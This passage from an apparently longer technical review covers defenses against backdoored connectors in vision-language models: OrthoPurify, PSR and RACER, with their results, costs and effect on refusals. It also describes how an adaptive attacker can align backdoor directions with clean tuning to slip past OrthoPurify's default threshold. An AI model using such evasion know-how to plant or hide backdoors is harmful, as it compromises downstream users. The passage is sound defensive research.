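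It is also unclear whether RACER would work on a poisoned connector. The researchers poisoned 15% of the training data and tuned the language model and the projector together, so the language model could learn to react abnormally to a trigger. When an attacker changes only the connector, the language model stays clean and may process the attacker's vectors as smoothly as any others. Wang and colleagues' region is even harder to target, because it lies far from clean inputs and RACER searches only close to them. Still, successfully repairing the language model could have an advantage over repairing the connector, because it might change how the language model responds to vectors in that region.

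### Using the weights from before the tuning

A defender who has the connector's weights from before the suspect tuning can undo part of that tuning and keep the rest. *ProjLens* subtracted the largest parts of the weight difference, regardless of what those parts did. This repaired the refusal backdoor but not the captioning ones. OrthoPurify, Yang and colleagues' method, subtracts only the parts that clean tuning would not have produced.

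Yang and colleagues compared a poisoned LLaVA-1.5 projector with one tuned only on clean data. They used SVD to find the leading input patterns (v₁, v₂ and so on) in each projector's weight change from tuning. Most of the poisoned projector's patterns lay within 30 degrees of the clean projector's, but one was more than 70 degrees away. The singular values were nearly identical, so the backdoor had not made the weight change larger or more concentrated. It had taken over a direction that clean tuning would have used for the task, which Yang and colleagues call direction hijacking.

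A defender has no cleanly tuned projector for comparison, but a very rough one is enough. OrthoPurify works in four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from the suspect ones and find the ten leading patterns of the difference.
2. Tune the original connector on 64 clean samples for only eight updates, subtract the original weights again, and find the ten leading patterns of this difference.
3. Compare the two sets. Any direction in the suspect set that is more than 50 degrees from everything in the clean set counts as hijacked.
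4. Remove the hijacked directions from the suspect weight difference.

The last step is a single calculation for each weight matrix,

W′ = W − ΔW D Dᵀ,

where W is the suspect matrix, ΔW the weight difference, and the columns of D are the hijacked directions. For an input along one of these directions, the repaired matrix does what the original one did. For an input at right angles to all of them, it does what the suspect one did. The short tuning run works because its main directions settle almost at once. After two updates, the hijacked directions it revealed had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with those found using a fully tuned clean projector.

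Yang and colleagues tested six attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, with one captioning and one question-answering task. They poisoned only the connector, so their tests are closer than RACER's to the case where someone downloads a poisoned component. They used 512 test images for each of the 24 combinations of attack, model and task. The ASR was between 82% and 100% before the repair and 0% after it in every combination. The repair took 46 seconds on one RTX 3090 graphics processor.

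A control experiment supports the explanation by showing that the choice of directions matters. For a patch trigger, removing the three hijacked directions reduced the ASR to 0%. Removing three random directions from the same ten left it at 71% on average, and removing the three that best matched clean tuning left it at 84%.

The repair usually had little effect on normal ability, and LLaVA's captioning often improved. But under the VLOOD attack, LLaVA's accuracy on questions fell from 70.2% to 61.4%. When Yang and colleagues applied OrthoPurify to a cleanly tuned LLaVA, accuracy fell from 71.0% to 66.9%. The study calls this loss negligible, but it is larger than that word suggests. The other three clean tests showed small gains. Using clean samples from a different source also lowered some caption scores, though it still removed the backdoor.

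OrthoPurify also found directions to remove in all the clean models. Its short clean run is only an approximation, and even two clean tuning runs never match perfectly. Finding a "hijacked" direction is therefore not evidence that a model is poisoned, so the method can't also be used to detect poisoning.

An attacker who expects OrthoPurify can bring the backdoor's directions closer to those of clean tuning. With the default limit of 50 degrees, the ASR then stayed above 91%. Lowering the limit to 30 degrees reduced the ASR to 25% or less, and 20 degrees reduced it to zero but lowered CIDEr by up to about eight points. Yang and colleagues suggest lowering the limit as far as normal ability allows. This is sensible because the defender can't know whether the attacker has planned for the default. But they tested the 20-degree limit on only one model with a patch trigger, so how much it would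 reduce normal ability with other models or triggers is unknown.

A repair is done once, while monitoring has to run on every request. Against a trigger patch that makes the model insert a phrase into an otherwise normal caption, the monitoring methods CleanSight and PurMM left attack success rates of 11.7% and 50.0% and slowed every answer by 50% and 219%, respectively. OrthoPurify, which repairs the model, reduced the rate to zero and added no delay.

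PSR, developed by Liu and colleagues, also needs the original connector. It uses 256 clean samples to find the output channels (single rows of a weight matrix) where changes do the most harm to normal answers, then copies the original weights back into 30% of the channels. It left an ASR of at most 1.7% across 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and at most 2.9% against attackers who had prepared for it. Restoring a random 30% of channels on LLaVA-1.5 still cut the ASR of a patch trigger in captioning from 99.4% to 0.7%, but random choice was much less reliable on Qwen3-VL, where it left an ASR of between 16% and 68%.

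Neither method has been tested on Wang and colleagues' backdoor. Both could be tried, since they started from a clean PandaGPT connector, but neither method can help if the supplier conceals the starting weights or trained the connector from scratch.

### A cost that caption scores miss

Repair can also make a model less safe. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) studied text models in which the defender already knows the trigger. They found that a single direction in the model's activations captured most of the backdoor, but it overlapped strongly with the directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Removing it also made the model more willing to comply with such requests. Their method, NEEDLE, removes the backdoor's direction while preserving four directions associated with refusal.

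The studies of RACER, OrthoPurify and PSR measured question answering and captioning but not refusals. RACER, which retrains the language model, probably carries the greatest risk of weakening them. When OrthoPurify and PSR change only the connector, they can't weaken refusals of text-only harmful requests, but they might affect how the model responds to harmful requests that involve an image. Anyone who repairs a model should therefore test its refusals before and after.

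### Repair, detection or replacement

Repairing every downloaded model protects against backdoors that a detector would miss, but it can also make clean models less accurate. Suppose a company downloads 1,000 models, ten of them poisoned, and its detector flags 90% of the poisoned models and 5% of the clean ones. If the company repairs only the flagged models, it repairs nine poisoned models and about 50 clean ones, and one poisoned model is deployed unrepaired. If it repairs everything, it repairs that model too, but the 990 clean models may each lose a few points of accuracy. A hospital would probably accept that loss, but a company that sorts holiday photographs might not.

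Computing time hardly affects this choice when a repair takes 46 seconds. Uncertainty matters more, because a defender without the trigger can't measure the ASR after a repair and has to rely on published results for other models and attacks. Those results are good for patch and blended-image triggers, but there are none yet for connectors like Wang and colleagues'.

Unlike repair, detection gives a company a reason to stop trusting the connector's supplier. The company can then discard the connector, check everything else from the same source and warn other users. Repairing the connector would make sense only if it had a valuable ability that the company couldn't get elsewhere.

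Replacing a poisoned connector with the original is often easier than it sounds. When PSR's developers restored every channel of a poisoned Qwen3-VL connector, in effect returning it to the original, the ASR was zero but the captioning score was only 69, compared with 123 to 126 after the partial repair. The original had not learned the captioning style that scores well on the test, but a defender can teach it that style with clean data. In Yang and colleagues' study, a LLaVA projector tuned only on clean data scored 125, about the same as the repaired ones. Fine-tuning a projector on 1,000 samples took them about 25 minutes, so a company with that much clean data can tune the original and never use the suspect weights. In Wang and colleagues' case, even this tuning may be unnecessary, because the image-poisoned connector captioned no better than the clean one it came from.

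Replacement therefore suits a company that has a trusted original and enough clean data for its task. OrthoPurify is a better fit for a company with only a few dozen clean samples, because it keeps most of what the supplier's tuning added. A company without an original can train a new connector, which costs roughly $100 in computing time for a model the size of LLaVA-1.5.

The hardest case is a connector trained from scratch for a very large language model, such as Baseten's projector for GLM-5.2. OrthoPurify and PSR need earlier weights, which such a connector doesn't have. RACER would require retraining a language model about a hundred times as large as any in its tests, and a new connector would be expensive to train. Most users can afford only to prune the connector, filter its inputs or monitor requests while the model is running.
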